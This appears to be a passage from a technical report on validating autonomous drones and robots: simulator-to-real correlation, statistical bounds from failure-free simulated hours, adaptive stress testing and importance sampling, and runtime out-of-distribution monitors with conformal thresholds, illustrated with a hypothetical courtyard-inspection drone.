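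Other simulators also rank policies well. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated scores and the results of 752 real trials in which robots picked up objects. It included fewer real trials of opening and closing things, and those correlations were positive but less certain.

A simulator's absolute scores can be too low or too high. In *GASE* (2026), a navigation policy for a ground robot did worse in a reconstructed scene than in the real place, because the simulator treated collisions more strictly. Habitat's sliding made simulated scores higher than real ones.

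All these tests used arms or ground robots, and few comparable tests exist for drones. The simulator used to develop the Abu Dhabi race winner was least accurate at predicting crash rates, which matter most for a safety claim.

### Video models as test environments

A learned video model, often called a world model, predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commands. The policy responds to the predicted images with new commands, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to build the scene or write down its physics, so the model could in principle learn from video how a window looks.

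In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this idea with eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, five tasks and more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, Veo ranked the versions correctly but predicted success rates that were too low. The team then used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects to the scenes, and reproduced the edited scenes with real props. For the best version, predicted and real success rates under these changes correlated at 0.86. Each simulated episode lasted only 8 seconds, people had to score the videos, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

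More often, video models make tasks too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found this with two models, but tested only three policies, with five real runs of each per task. *DreamTrue* (2026), which compared a video model with a physics simulator, not a real robot, describes how this can happen. When a robot's grasp fails, the model may still generate a video of the gripper lifting the object. For a drone, the equivalent would be a video of it flying through a closed window.

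Training a video model on failures as well as successes brings its predicted success rates closer to the real ones. *ProWorld* (2026) compared predicted and real success rates for 12 combinations of policy and task. For a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time, the paper's fitted line predicts 26% when the model is trained without failure data and 19% when it is trained with it. The correlation between predicted and real rates barely reflects this improvement, rising only from 0.93 to 0.95.

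*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation among these studies, 0.983 for six policies with 90 trials each, but its test was more limited. The model received the first image and the complete sequence of the policy's commands, so the policy never had to react to the predicted images. This tests whether the model can predict the effects of a series of commands, but not whether its images would lead the policy to issue the same commands.

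A good result on one task also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared how well six video models reproduced the types and stages of failure when a humanoid robot swept up trash and collected clothes. Which model was most accurate depended on the task and on which aspect of failure was measured. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), additional training on the physical state of the scene raised the average correlation over four tasks from 0.602 to 0.885, but made little difference on a task with a Rubik's Cube, where the correlation was already high.

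### How a few real trials can correct many simulated ones

Matched trials can do more than grade a simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use them to correct its results, with a method called prediction-powered inference. They run a policy in n real environments and in simulated copies of them, then in N further simulated environments. If Y is a real result and f a simulated one, the basic estimate of the policy's real performance is

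estimate = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

The first term is the average result of the additional simulations. The second, called the rectifier, is the average difference between real and simulated results in the matched trials.

Suppose the courtyard firm picks 60 customer sites at random and flies one inspection at each. The real drone succeeds at 36 sites (60%) and the simulated drone at 42 (70%), so the simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points. In 2,000 simulations of other sites, the drone succeeds 72% of the time. The corrected estimate is 72 − 10 = 62%.

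The estimate's variance is approximately

Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

Running more simulations shrinks the first term but not the second. If the real and simulated results agreed at 52 of the 60 sites, the standard error of the corrected estimate would be about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for the 60 real flights alone. Without a simulator, the firm would need about 111 real flights to get the standard error down to 4.6 points.

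The method saves real flights only if Y − f, the real result minus the simulated one, varies less than Y. This requires the simulated drone to fail at many of the same sites as the real one. If the simulated drone always succeeds, the method saves no flights, because the differences vary exactly as much as the real results. A high SRCC doesn't guarantee that the failures match, because it compares averages across policies. A simulator could rank ten policies perfectly and still be useless here if its drone failed at different sites from the real one.

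Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm picking up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 matched trials. The method reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25% for one policy, where the correlation between matched results was 0.72, and by just over 20% for a second, where the correlation was 0.59. The savings were smaller than in the courtyard example, partly because the team used stricter confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples.

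They then repeated the second test without one of the four starting positions, which was harder than the others in both simulation and reality. The correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. Most of the simulator's usefulness had apparently come from predicting that this position was harder.

The guarantee depends on drawing the real and simulated environments independently from the same distribution, and on choosing at random which of them get a real trial. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate the first condition, because they had about 120 real objects and took most of the additional simulated objects from a separate library of 3D models. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same method to scenes copied from real places with Gaussian splatting.

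Choosing trials deliberately could save more effort. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the results so far to choose the next combination of camera position, table height and object position to test, within a limit of 100 real trials. An engineer who concentrates on difficult cases this way can't simply average the results, because the difficult cases would count for too much.

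### Why a correction made in one light can fail in another

The rectifier estimates the simulator's error under the conditions of the matched trials. If ℓ stands for the light, that error is

b(ℓ) = J_real(ℓ) − J_sim(ℓ)

Flights at noon measure b(noon). Using the same correction at dusk assumes that b(dusk) equals b(noon), and more noon flights cannot test that assumption.

The assumption would have failed badly for the forest drone trained under one lighting condition. The drone did about as well under cloud as in the simulator, so matched trials on cloudy days would have given a correction of about zero. With that correction, the estimate for twilight would have been about 60 points too high.

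Including different kinds of light in the matched trials helps, but the overall success rate still depends on how often each kind occurs. Suppose a drone succeeds in 90% of its daylight inspections and 30% of those at dusk. If one inspection in ten takes place at dusk, its overall success rate is 84%, and a random sample of matched flights should give roughly that figure. In winter, when perhaps four in ten take place at dusk, the rate falls to 66%, although neither the drone nor the simulator has changed.

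Changes in lighting do not always matter this much. Badithela and colleagues also compared two versions of their simulator with different lighting, treating one as reality, and the matched results had a correlation of 0.97. But both versions used simulated cameras, which may not wash out or lag as real ones do. For their real trials, they had adjusted the simulated lights to maximize the policy's performance in simulation, so the lighting may not have matched that of the real room. Kadian and colleagues list lighting among the settings that engineers could tune to improve the correlation between simulated and real results, but they varied only sliding and movement error. Choromanski and colleagues edited the backgrounds and objects in their scenes, but not the lighting.

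The courtyard firm would therefore need 60 matched flights at noon, 60 in low sun and 60 after dark, or 180 in total. If it can afford only the noon flights, it can correct its simulated results for noon but has no measured correction for the late afternoon, when its first customer wants the drone to fly.

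## What thousands of simulated hours can prove

Simulated flights cost the courtyard firm far less than real ones, so it may try to make up for the dusk flights it can't afford with a very long simulator run. Suppose its drone flies 10,000 simulated hours without a failure. That is more than a year of continuous flight, but a simulator running 1,000 copies at once in real time would finish in ten hours.

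### The bound from a run without failures

Let λ be the drone's true failure rate per hour. If the hours are independent and λ is small, the chance of completing N hours without a failure is

(1 − λ)^N ≈ e^(−λN)

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

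For 10,000 hours without a failure, the bound is 0.0003 failures per hour, or about one failure every 3,300 hours. The true rate may be much lower, but it may also be higher, since a drone that fails at exactly this rate would still complete 10,000 hours without a failure one time in twenty.

A run with some failures also gives an upper bound on the failure rate, about 4.7/N after one failure and 6.3/N after two, as long as the firm fixed N in advance and counts every run. A clean run is less convincing if the firm changes the software after each crash and starts again. A drone whose failure rate stays at 0.0003 through ten such attempts has a 40% chance of at least one clean run.

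### What has to be true for the bound to hold

The calculation counts each hour as a new, independent test. Suppose the 10,000 hours consist of 100 courtyard layouts with 100 hours in each, and the drone either copes with a layout every time or fails in it at once. The repeats then add no information, so the firm has tested only 100 layouts, and the drone may fail in up to 3% of layouts. Varying the wind between repeats would make them more informative, but probably not as informative as new layouts.

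The simulated hours also have to contain the same proportion of dusk flights, and of every other condition, as the customers' hours.

Finally, the simulated drone has to fail as often as the real one would under the same conditions. Real flights under matching conditions can test this, but only for the kinds of light and surface they include. Simulating more hours doesn't help, because they come from the same simulator.

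### A million hours without glass

Let q be the share of real hours that involve something the simulator leaves out. The real failure rate is then

λ_real = (1 − q) × λ_covered + q × λ_missing

where λ_covered is the rate in the conditions that the simulator reproduces and λ_missing the rate in the others. Say that 0.5% of the courtyard drone's real hours involve sunlit glass, which the simulator lacks, and that the drone fails there once in ten hours. Even if it never fails anywhere else, its failure rate is at least

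0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005 per hour

This rate already exceeds the simulator's bound of 0.0003. A fleet flying 100,000 hours a year would have about 50 such failures.

The firm could extend its run to a million simulated hours, which would tighten the bound to 0.000003. The real rate would still be at least 0.0005, about 170 times the bound. The bound is calculated correctly, but it applies only to the simulated world, which has no sunlit glass.

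If the firm doesn't know how its drone behaves in the conditions the simulator omits, it has to allow for about one failure per hour in them. To claim an overall rate below 0.0003 failures per hour, it would then need to know that those conditions occur in less than 0.03% of real hours.

### How far a car would have to drive

Real hours in ordinary use include whatever the simulator omits, but a firm may need an impossible number of them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to demonstrate their reliability. For a test without failures, they use the exact form of the same bound,

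n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the confidence level and R the chance of getting through one mile without a failure. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so R is 99.9999989%. At 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

That figure assumes that the cars never kill anyone during the test. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for more demanding claims and more common events:

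| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, after a test without failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement.

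The same statistical limit applies to drone testing. Even if Amazon's 1,300 hours of physical testing had been free of failures, they would support an upper bound no lower than 0.0023 failures per hour, or one in about 430 hours.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't demonstrate safety through road tests alone. They recommend adding other methods, including simulation and pilot studies, but expect some uncertainty to remain even with these methods.

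### Searching for the most likely failure

If a drone fails once in 100,000 simulated hours, engineers who sample test conditions at random will need to simulate about that many hours to find each failure. *Falsification* instead uses a search algorithm that looks for failures by changing the test conditions according to earlier results. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) notes that falsification works on much larger systems than mathematical proof does, but generally can't prove that a system has no failures.

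Their own method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely failure. It trains an opponent that chooses a disturbance x at every time step, such as a gust, a sensor error or another aircraft's turn. The aim is to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … , provided that the run ends in a failure

where s is the state of the simulation and p the probability of the disturbance in that state. Without the probabilities, the search would return useless results, because an opponent with a free hand can nearly always cause a crash. It could make an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment.

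The opponent learns by reinforcement learning from a reward with three parts:

- At each step, it receives log p(x | s), which is a larger penalty for a less likely disturbance.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses an amount equal to the miss distance, a measure of how close the system came to failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a drone would be pushed into a wall by either one gust with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or five successive gusts with a probability of 1 in 10 each. The total is −6.9 for the single gust and −11.5 for the five, so the opponent learns to use the single gust. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure.

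The method works without access to the simulator's internals. At each step, it sets the seed of the random number generator and receives the probability of what happened, the miss distance, and whether the system failed. Lee and colleagues used it to search for the most likely near misses between two or three aircraft in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, and reported the results to the development team. Some of the same researchers extended the method to self-driving cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) and to a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020).

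Such a search gives engineers a failure scenario and its probability, but not the overall failure rate. That rate is the sum of the probabilities of every way to fail, and many unlikely failures can add up to more than the most likely one.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling does estimate a rate. Engineers draw test conditions from a distribution q(x) in which dangerous events are common, instead of from their natural distribution P(x). They then give each failure a weight that undoes the exaggeration:

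failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ [ 1 if test i fails, otherwise 0 ] × P(x_i) / q(x_i)

For example, suppose a violent gust occurs in 1 flight out of 10,000 and brings the drone down half the time, so the true crash rate from gusts is 0.00005 per flight. In 1,000 ordinary simulated flights, the firm would most likely see no gusts. If it puts a gust into half of them, it would see about 250 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the gust's real probability divided by its simulated probability, or 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is then 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005, which matches the true rate.

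The estimate is right on average only if q gives some chance to every condition in which the system can fail and the natural distribution P is accurate. If violent gusts occur in 1 flight out of 1,000 but have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under P, the estimate is ten times too low, however many flights the firm simulates.

A good q is hard to choose by hand for traffic, where many vehicles act many times a second. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a network to choose it. The surrounding cars in their simulator usually behave as recorded human drivers do, but at selected moments the network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cut in front of the car under test. The team removed moments with no information about crashes from the training data, which discarded more than 99% of the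 time steps.

Each test was 400 metres of driving on a simulated two-lane highway. The car crashed in about 1 in 6.3 million tests in natural traffic and about 1 in 310 in adversarial traffic, so each adversarial crash counted, on average, as roughly 1/20,000 of a crash. To estimate the natural crash rate to within 30%, the team needed 91,000 tests in adversarial traffic instead of 190 million in natural traffic.

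They also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one, compared with more than 20 million in natural traffic.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the crash rate in the simulator's natural traffic. They take this rate to represent real-world safety because the traffic model comes from recordings of real driving. The recordings show how people drive but not what low sun does to a camera, and the team varied only the traffic and the shape of the road. The other vehicles on the test tracks were also virtual, so no light from them reached the real car's cameras. Feng and colleagues suggest that others could add weather by collecting suitable data.

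### A search among obstacles

*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) searches for failures in PX4-Avoidance, an open-source program that uses a camera to steer drones around obstacles. Each test places two boxes near the drone's route and is critical if the drone passes within 1.5 metres of one. One simulated flight can take several minutes, according to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025), an entry in a competition for such searches.

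To save time, Shrinah and colleagues trained a small network on 2,716 random tests to predict how close the drone would come to a box. The network then screened many candidate layouts, and the full simulator ran only those that looked dangerous and differed from each other. On average, 42% of these tests were critical, compared with about 10% of random ones. Finding 100 critical tests therefore takes about 240 simulated flights instead of 1,000, not counting the training flights. The predictions were less reliable for missions with a different kind of flight path from the one used in training.

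The team chose the layouts for their difficulty and applied no weights to correct for it, so the 42% does not estimate how often the drone would come too close in use. The search was also narrow. Ten numbers described each test by setting the size, position and rotation of the two boxes, so the search could not produce glare or a pane of glass.

### A search that included the time of day

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from images taken by a camera on the right wing, and a controller steers the aircraft towards the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used the X-Plane flight simulator to look for cases where the system failed. They varied the aircraft's starting position and direction, the clouds, the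 rain and the time of day. To pass a test, the aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

TaxiNet passed 55.2% of about 4,000 random tests and left the runway in 9.1%. Fremont and colleagues then plotted the results against each condition. The system failed consistently in the dim early morning and where another runway crossed its own. More surprisingly, it did badly on clear afternoons, even though the image was bright and the system had performed very well at noon.

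The team noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the camera image shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the tests with shadows switched off in X-Plane, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also reran the failed tests using the true position instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft passed every time, so the network had caused all the failures.

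After retraining on more varied simulated images, the system passed 82% of the tests. A version with extra training images from the start of the runway and the crossing passed 86% and left the runway in 0.5%, but it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype.

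The shadow experiment also shows that such searches can find only faults triggered by conditions the simulator draws. In a simpler simulator without shadows, the same search would have found no fault on clear afternoons. Similarly, X-Plane seemed to draw rain only when the setting was about 25% or higher, so the tests couldn't reveal a problem with drizzle.

### Why a search cannot leave its simulator

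Each of these methods chooses only among conditions that its simulator can produce. The opponent in adaptive stress testing picks from a list of disturbances, and the courtyard firm's list doesn't include sunlit glass. Importance sampling can multiply the probability of a rare event by a million, but if the simulator has no glass, the probability of encountering it remains zero. Learned traffic can find subtle combinations of manoeuvres, but only of those the simulated cars can perform.

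The opponent must be able to control the sensor's errors, and those errors must have realistic probabilities. Adding glass to the scene is not enough if the simulated sensor always detects it. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* lists more realistic sensor models as future work.

Real flights also expose failures caused by conditions that nobody thought to vary in simulation. In *Performance-Guided Refinement for Visual Aerial Navigation using Editable Gaussian Splatting* (2025), a drone flew through gates on real courses that matched its simulated ones and succeeded at least 93% of the time, slightly less often than in simulation. One of the main causes of failure was a ladder in the background, which the network mistook for a gate. A search over gate positions would find that fault only if the simulated room contained a similar ladder.

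A search can also return failures that don't exist in reality. An opponent will exploit simulator errors that harm the policy, just as training exploits errors that favour it. If the simulated motors respond too slowly, the opponent may find crashes that the real drone would avoid. Engineers have to confirm a simulated failure on real hardware, or at least explain its cause, before they redesign the drone to prevent it.

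### What simulation does better than real flight

For some purposes, simulated testing is better than real flight. Engineers can simulate a collision, a storm or the loss of satellite positioning a thousand times. In real tests, they might wait months for the right storm and lose a drone each time. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that many commercial developers nevertheless skip simulation and rely on real flights alone. It describes this practice as wasteful and hazardous, because early faults can then cause crashes.

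A simulated failure is also stronger evidence than a simulated success. Ten thousand simulated hours without a failure don't establish how a robot will behave near glass, but a single crash with an understandable cause can be enough to stop a release.

Exact replay makes such causes easier to find. In Lee and colleagues' method, engineers can use the sequence of random seeds to reproduce a failure step by step as often as they like, then change one thing at a time. Fremont and colleagues confirmed their explanation by removing the aircraft's shadow in simulation and leaving everything else the same, which nobody could do with a real aircraft on a sunny afternoon.

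The case is especially strong after a software change. A new version has no flight record, and a firm that releases an update every month can't fly thousands of real hours for each. It can run the same simulated scenarios overnight on both versions and look for any that only the new version fails. Lee and colleagues built a variant of adaptive stress testing for this purpose. It runs two simulators side by side and rewards the opponent for causing a failure in one system but not the other. Simulator errors matter less in this comparison when they affect both versions equally.

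Recordings of real flights can also serve as regression tests. Jiang and colleagues describe feeding recorded sensor data to new software before its release. This partly solves the problem of missing conditions, because real readings of rain or glass contain effects that no one has to model. If Bloomberg's account of the Pendleton crashes is right, replaying raw lidar data from earlier flights in rain might have shown that the updated software reported a landing while the drone was still in the air.

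However, a recording doesn't change in response to what the software does. If the new software turns left where the old software flew straight, the remaining images show the wrong place. Replay is therefore good for testing a single judgement, such as whether the drone has landed or whether there is a pane of glass ahead, but much less useful for testing a whole flight.

### Which claims need real flights

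Jiang and colleagues recommend four stages of testing. Engineers begin with software in a simulated world and then connect the real flight computer to that world, which exposes delays and faulty interfaces. Next they fly the drone in a controlled space with nets or tethers, and finally in the open. The kind of evidence that the courtyard firm needs depends on what it wants to claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
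|---|---|
| The new version fails in a scenario that the old one handled | Simulation or replayed recordings |
| The planner rarely hits a wall that is on its map | Simulation, with physics checked against real flights |
| The flight computer responds quickly enough | Real flight computer connected to a simulator, then real flights |
| The drone detects sunlit glass | Real sensor in front of real glass, in that light |
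| The drone fails less than once in 3,300 hours of customer use | Real flights in the conditions of use, possibly combined with simulation |

The firm can test the last claim with far less flying by concentrating on the gap it knows about. Suppose it trusts its million simulated hours for everything except sunlit glass. To keep the overall failure rate near 0.0003 per hour, the rate near sunlit glass must be below 0.0003 / 0.005 = 0.06 per hour. By the 3/N rule, showing this takes 50 hours near sunlit glass without a failure. In ordinary use, the drone would need 10,000 hours to spend that long near it. If the drone fails there once every ten hours on average, the firm has a 99% chance of seeing a failure within the 50 hours.

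The 50 hours must cover many different façades to be independent. A safety pilot or a tether can stop the drone just before it hits a pane, so a failure need not destroy the drone. Because the two bounds each hold with 95% confidence, the combined claim is guaranteed only 90% confidence.

This shortcut depends on knowing what the simulator leaves out and how often customers encounter it. A survey of their buildings could supply the 0.5% figure, but it would miss omissions that nobody has thought of. To bound the risk from those, the firm needs real operating hours from its customers' ordinary jobs, without choosing which jobs to include. After 1,000 such hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003 per hour, ten times the bound that 10,000 simulated hours appeared to establish.

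## Detecting unfamiliar conditions in flight and falling back safely

Customers' drones will eventually encounter untested conditions during ordinary jobs. A drone does not have to fly well in all of them if it can detect the change and do something simpler and safer. This requires a runtime monitor, which is software that checks during flight whether the system's inputs and outputs are still reliable. It also requires a fallback manoeuvre that works in the conditions that triggered the monitor.

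The simplest monitors enforce the operational design domain. The courtyard firm could forbid flights when the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon, a rule that needs only a clock and the drone's position. Engineers can verify such a rule completely, but it covers only conditions that someone thought to specify and the drone can measure. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to cover the rest by checking whether the current sensor data resemble the training data.

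### What the detectors compute

Many detectors measure a distance in feature space. A network reduces each image to a list of features z, and engineers record the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features over the training images. The monitor then computes the Mahalanobis distance of each new image:

d(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

This distance measures each feature's deviation from its average in units of how much that feature normally varies. Suppose one feature averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and another, unrelated to it, averages 50 with a standard deviation of 2. An image that scores 110 and 60 is one standard deviation from the average on the first and five on the second, so its distance is √(1 + 25), or about 5.1. The detector can respond only to what the features retain, so if a window and an opening produce the same features, they have the same distance.

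In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) measure unfamiliarity with two neural networks instead of a mean and covariance. They freeze the first network with random weights and train the second to reproduce its outputs on data from successful runs. The second network was not trained on unfamiliar data, so its error tends to be larger there.

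Other detectors use reconstruction error. An autoencoder compresses an image x into a short code and rebuilds it as x̂. One trained only on familiar images usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor raises an alarm when ‖x − x̂‖² is large. The monitor can miss an image washed out to white, because a blank rectangle is easy to rebuild.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Training pushes them towards the same answers on familiar images but not on others, so wide disagreement suggests an unfamiliar input. Five networks need about five times the computing power of one, and they can all learn the same mistake from their shared data.

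Some policies sample actions from a learned distribution, so a monitor can instead compare several samples from one policy. The variance of these samples is a poor measure of uncertainty. If a drone can pass a pillar on either side, half its samples may go left and half right, which makes the variance high even though both routes are good. Römer and colleagues therefore use entropy, which stays low when the samples form a few tight groups and rises when they scatter.

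Two sensors that measure the same thing can check each other. If they report distances z₁ and z₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the quantity

(z₁ − z₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

averages about 1 while both work. Suppose a sonar reports 2 metres and a depth camera 6, each with a typical error of 10 centimetres. The result is 800, far too large for ordinary noise. The check doesn't identify the faulty sensor, but the drone can act on the shorter distance to be safe.

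Measurements from a single camera can be checked against each other if the system locates more points than it needs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates several points on a runway. A method adapted from satellite navigation then tests how well the points fit together. When the researchers displaced some of the predicted points by 184 metres, the error left after fitting distinguished these cases from normal ones.

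Simpler checks monitor the camera's health through measures such as exposure time, the share of saturated pixels, the number of features being tracked, or the time since the last usable image. Detectable features become much scarcer in low light, and *Benchmarking Visual Feature Representations for LiDAR-Inertial-Visual Odometry Under Challenging Conditions* notes that some programs respond by lowering their detection threshold. This raises the count by admitting weaker points, so a monitor that only counts features may miss the problem. Zhu and colleagues point out that existing evaluations rarely establish how much degradation makes tracking fail, so it is also hard to choose a minimum count.

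The position-tracking program usually reports its own uncertainty, but that figure can be far too low to serve as a reliable alarm. In *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*, Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026) made a visual-inertial program fail by moving fast and flying towards blank surfaces. Its error grew well beyond the range the program had reported as nearly certain. Such a program can absorb bad visual data by changing its estimate of the accelerometer's bias, and then report a wrong position with little uncertainty.

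One monitor checks the estimated velocity. The estimate normally changes smoothly, but it jitters when the camera and inertial sensors conflict. The monitor computes the power of the fast fluctuations, for example those above 10 hertz, over the last second and raises an alarm when that power exceeds a threshold.

### Conformal calibration and its limits

Every one of these scores needs a threshold. Conformal calibration sets it from a sample of successful flights. Engineers take the highest score from each of n flights, sort these scores, and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

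k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm during a flight. The brackets mean rounding up. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs and an α of 5%. This makes k equal to 19, so the threshold was the highest score of all.

The reasoning requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. If a twentieth successful flight comes from the same conditions as the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new flight scores higher than all the others is at most 1 in 20.

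That 5% is an average over all the samples of 19 flights that the engineers might have collected. For their particular sample, the false-alarm rate exceeds 10% if all 19 scores fall in the lowest 90% of the distribution, which has a 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, chance of happening. More calibration flights reduce this variation.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new flight with any calibration flight would not change the probabilities. A flight at dusk is not exchangeable with 19 flights at noon. Its scores may all be higher even when the drone is flying well, so that every dusk flight sets off the alarm. They may also stay low while the drone is in trouble. The monitor was installed for flights in unfamiliar conditions like these, but the 5% figure does not apply to them.

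Even in familiar conditions, an alarm threshold based on successful flights limits only false alarms. To limit missed failures, engineers need examples of failures. If they record 19 flights in which perception failed and set the threshold just below the lowest of the 19 peak scores, the chance of missing the next failure of the same kind is at most 5%. If the detector is poor, that threshold may be so low that successful flights also set off the alarm.

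In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) calibrated their monitor with examples of the shift they expected. Successive images in a flight are too alike to count as independent examples, so they adapted the calibration method to give one guarantee for the whole flight. They tested it on a simulated taxiing aircraft whose vision network had been trained on clear mornings. Without the monitor, the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs after it began to rain. Calibration took far fewer examples than retraining the network would have. The courtyard firm could calibrate a monitor for glare in the same way, but the guarantee would not cover fog.

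### Unusual images and dangerous ones

A drone can handle many unfamiliar images and still fail on familiar ones. In the 2024 paper *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, a quadrotor had to land on a red box. A keyboard on the ground set off its fast anomaly detector, but a language model classified the keyboard as harmless and the landing continued. When another quadrotor was already on the red box, the system diverted to a blue one.

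Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, found that unfamiliarity can be a poor predictor of failure. Their network located runways in 2,212 synthetic images and made an error in about 20%. One monitor flagged images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) or amount of edges. It rejected 19% of the images and caught 20% of the errors, so rejecting images at random would have done about as well. A monitor of the network's internal features also caught 20% of the errors but rejected only 11% of images.

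Dario and colleagues then degraded the images artificially. At the middle level of added brightness, the image-property monitor caught 99% of the errors but rejected 98% of all images. In medium fog, the network was still right on 74% of the images, but the monitor rejected about four-fifths of those.

Römer and colleagues tried to separate the two by requiring both an unfamiliar input and scattered actions before raising an alarm. They tested this on five tasks for robot arms and other ground-based robots, three of them simulated. The table sets their averages beside the results of Dario and Lanegger's teams:

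| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks, both scores high, sensitive thresholds | 91% of failed runs | 35% of successful runs | 30% of maximum run length |
| Robot tasks, both scores high, conformal thresholds | 72% of failed runs | 16% of successful runs | 47% of maximum run length |
| Robot tasks, either score high, sensitive thresholds | 100% of failed runs | 95% of successful runs | 2% of maximum run length |
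| Runway images, three monitors combined | 48% of images with errors | 39% of correct images | Not applicable |
| Drone flight, jitter in lidar-inertial velocity | 57% of faulty moments | 1.5% of healthy moments | Not measured |

The sensitive thresholds gave earlier warnings but have no conformal guarantee. An alarm 30% of the way through the maximum run length also doesn't show how much time remained before the failure. In a later test with general-purpose robot policies, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that the novelty score alone wrongly flagged about 60% of successful real-robot runs.

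Only Lanegger and colleagues used real drone flights, 23 minutes of them outdoors, with about a minute and a half of faults. Changing light was one of several causes of these faults. At the same false-alarm setting, their monitor caught 45% of the faulty moments of the visual-inertial program, which tended to drift slowly. Slow drift and complete sensor dropouts produce little jitter. A separate check can easily catch a dropout, but drift is harder to distinguish from real motion.

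### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 0.5% of the moments in a drone's working life are truly unfamiliar. A detector catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 moments, 500 are unfamiliar and the detector catches 475. The other 99,500 produce 1,990 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

475 / (475 + 1,990) ≈ 19%

Four out of five of the detector's alarms are false because familiar moments are 199 times as common as unfamiliar ones. Increasing the detection rate to 100% would raise the share of correct alarms only to about 20%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 83%.

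Tests can overstate how often a monitor's alarms will be right in ordinary service. In Lanegger and colleagues' recordings, 86% of the alarms for the lidar program were right, but faults made up a much larger share of the data than they would in ordinary service. If only 0.5% of moments in flight were faulty, about 16% of the same monitor's alarms would be right.

Requiring two alarms in a row helps only a little, because false alarms, like missed panes, tend to persist from one image to the next. Römer and colleagues add up each score over a short window, which greatly reduced false alarms compared with judging each moment separately. Adding up scores delays the alarm, though, and the courtyard drone has only about 1.2 seconds to spare when it approaches a wall.

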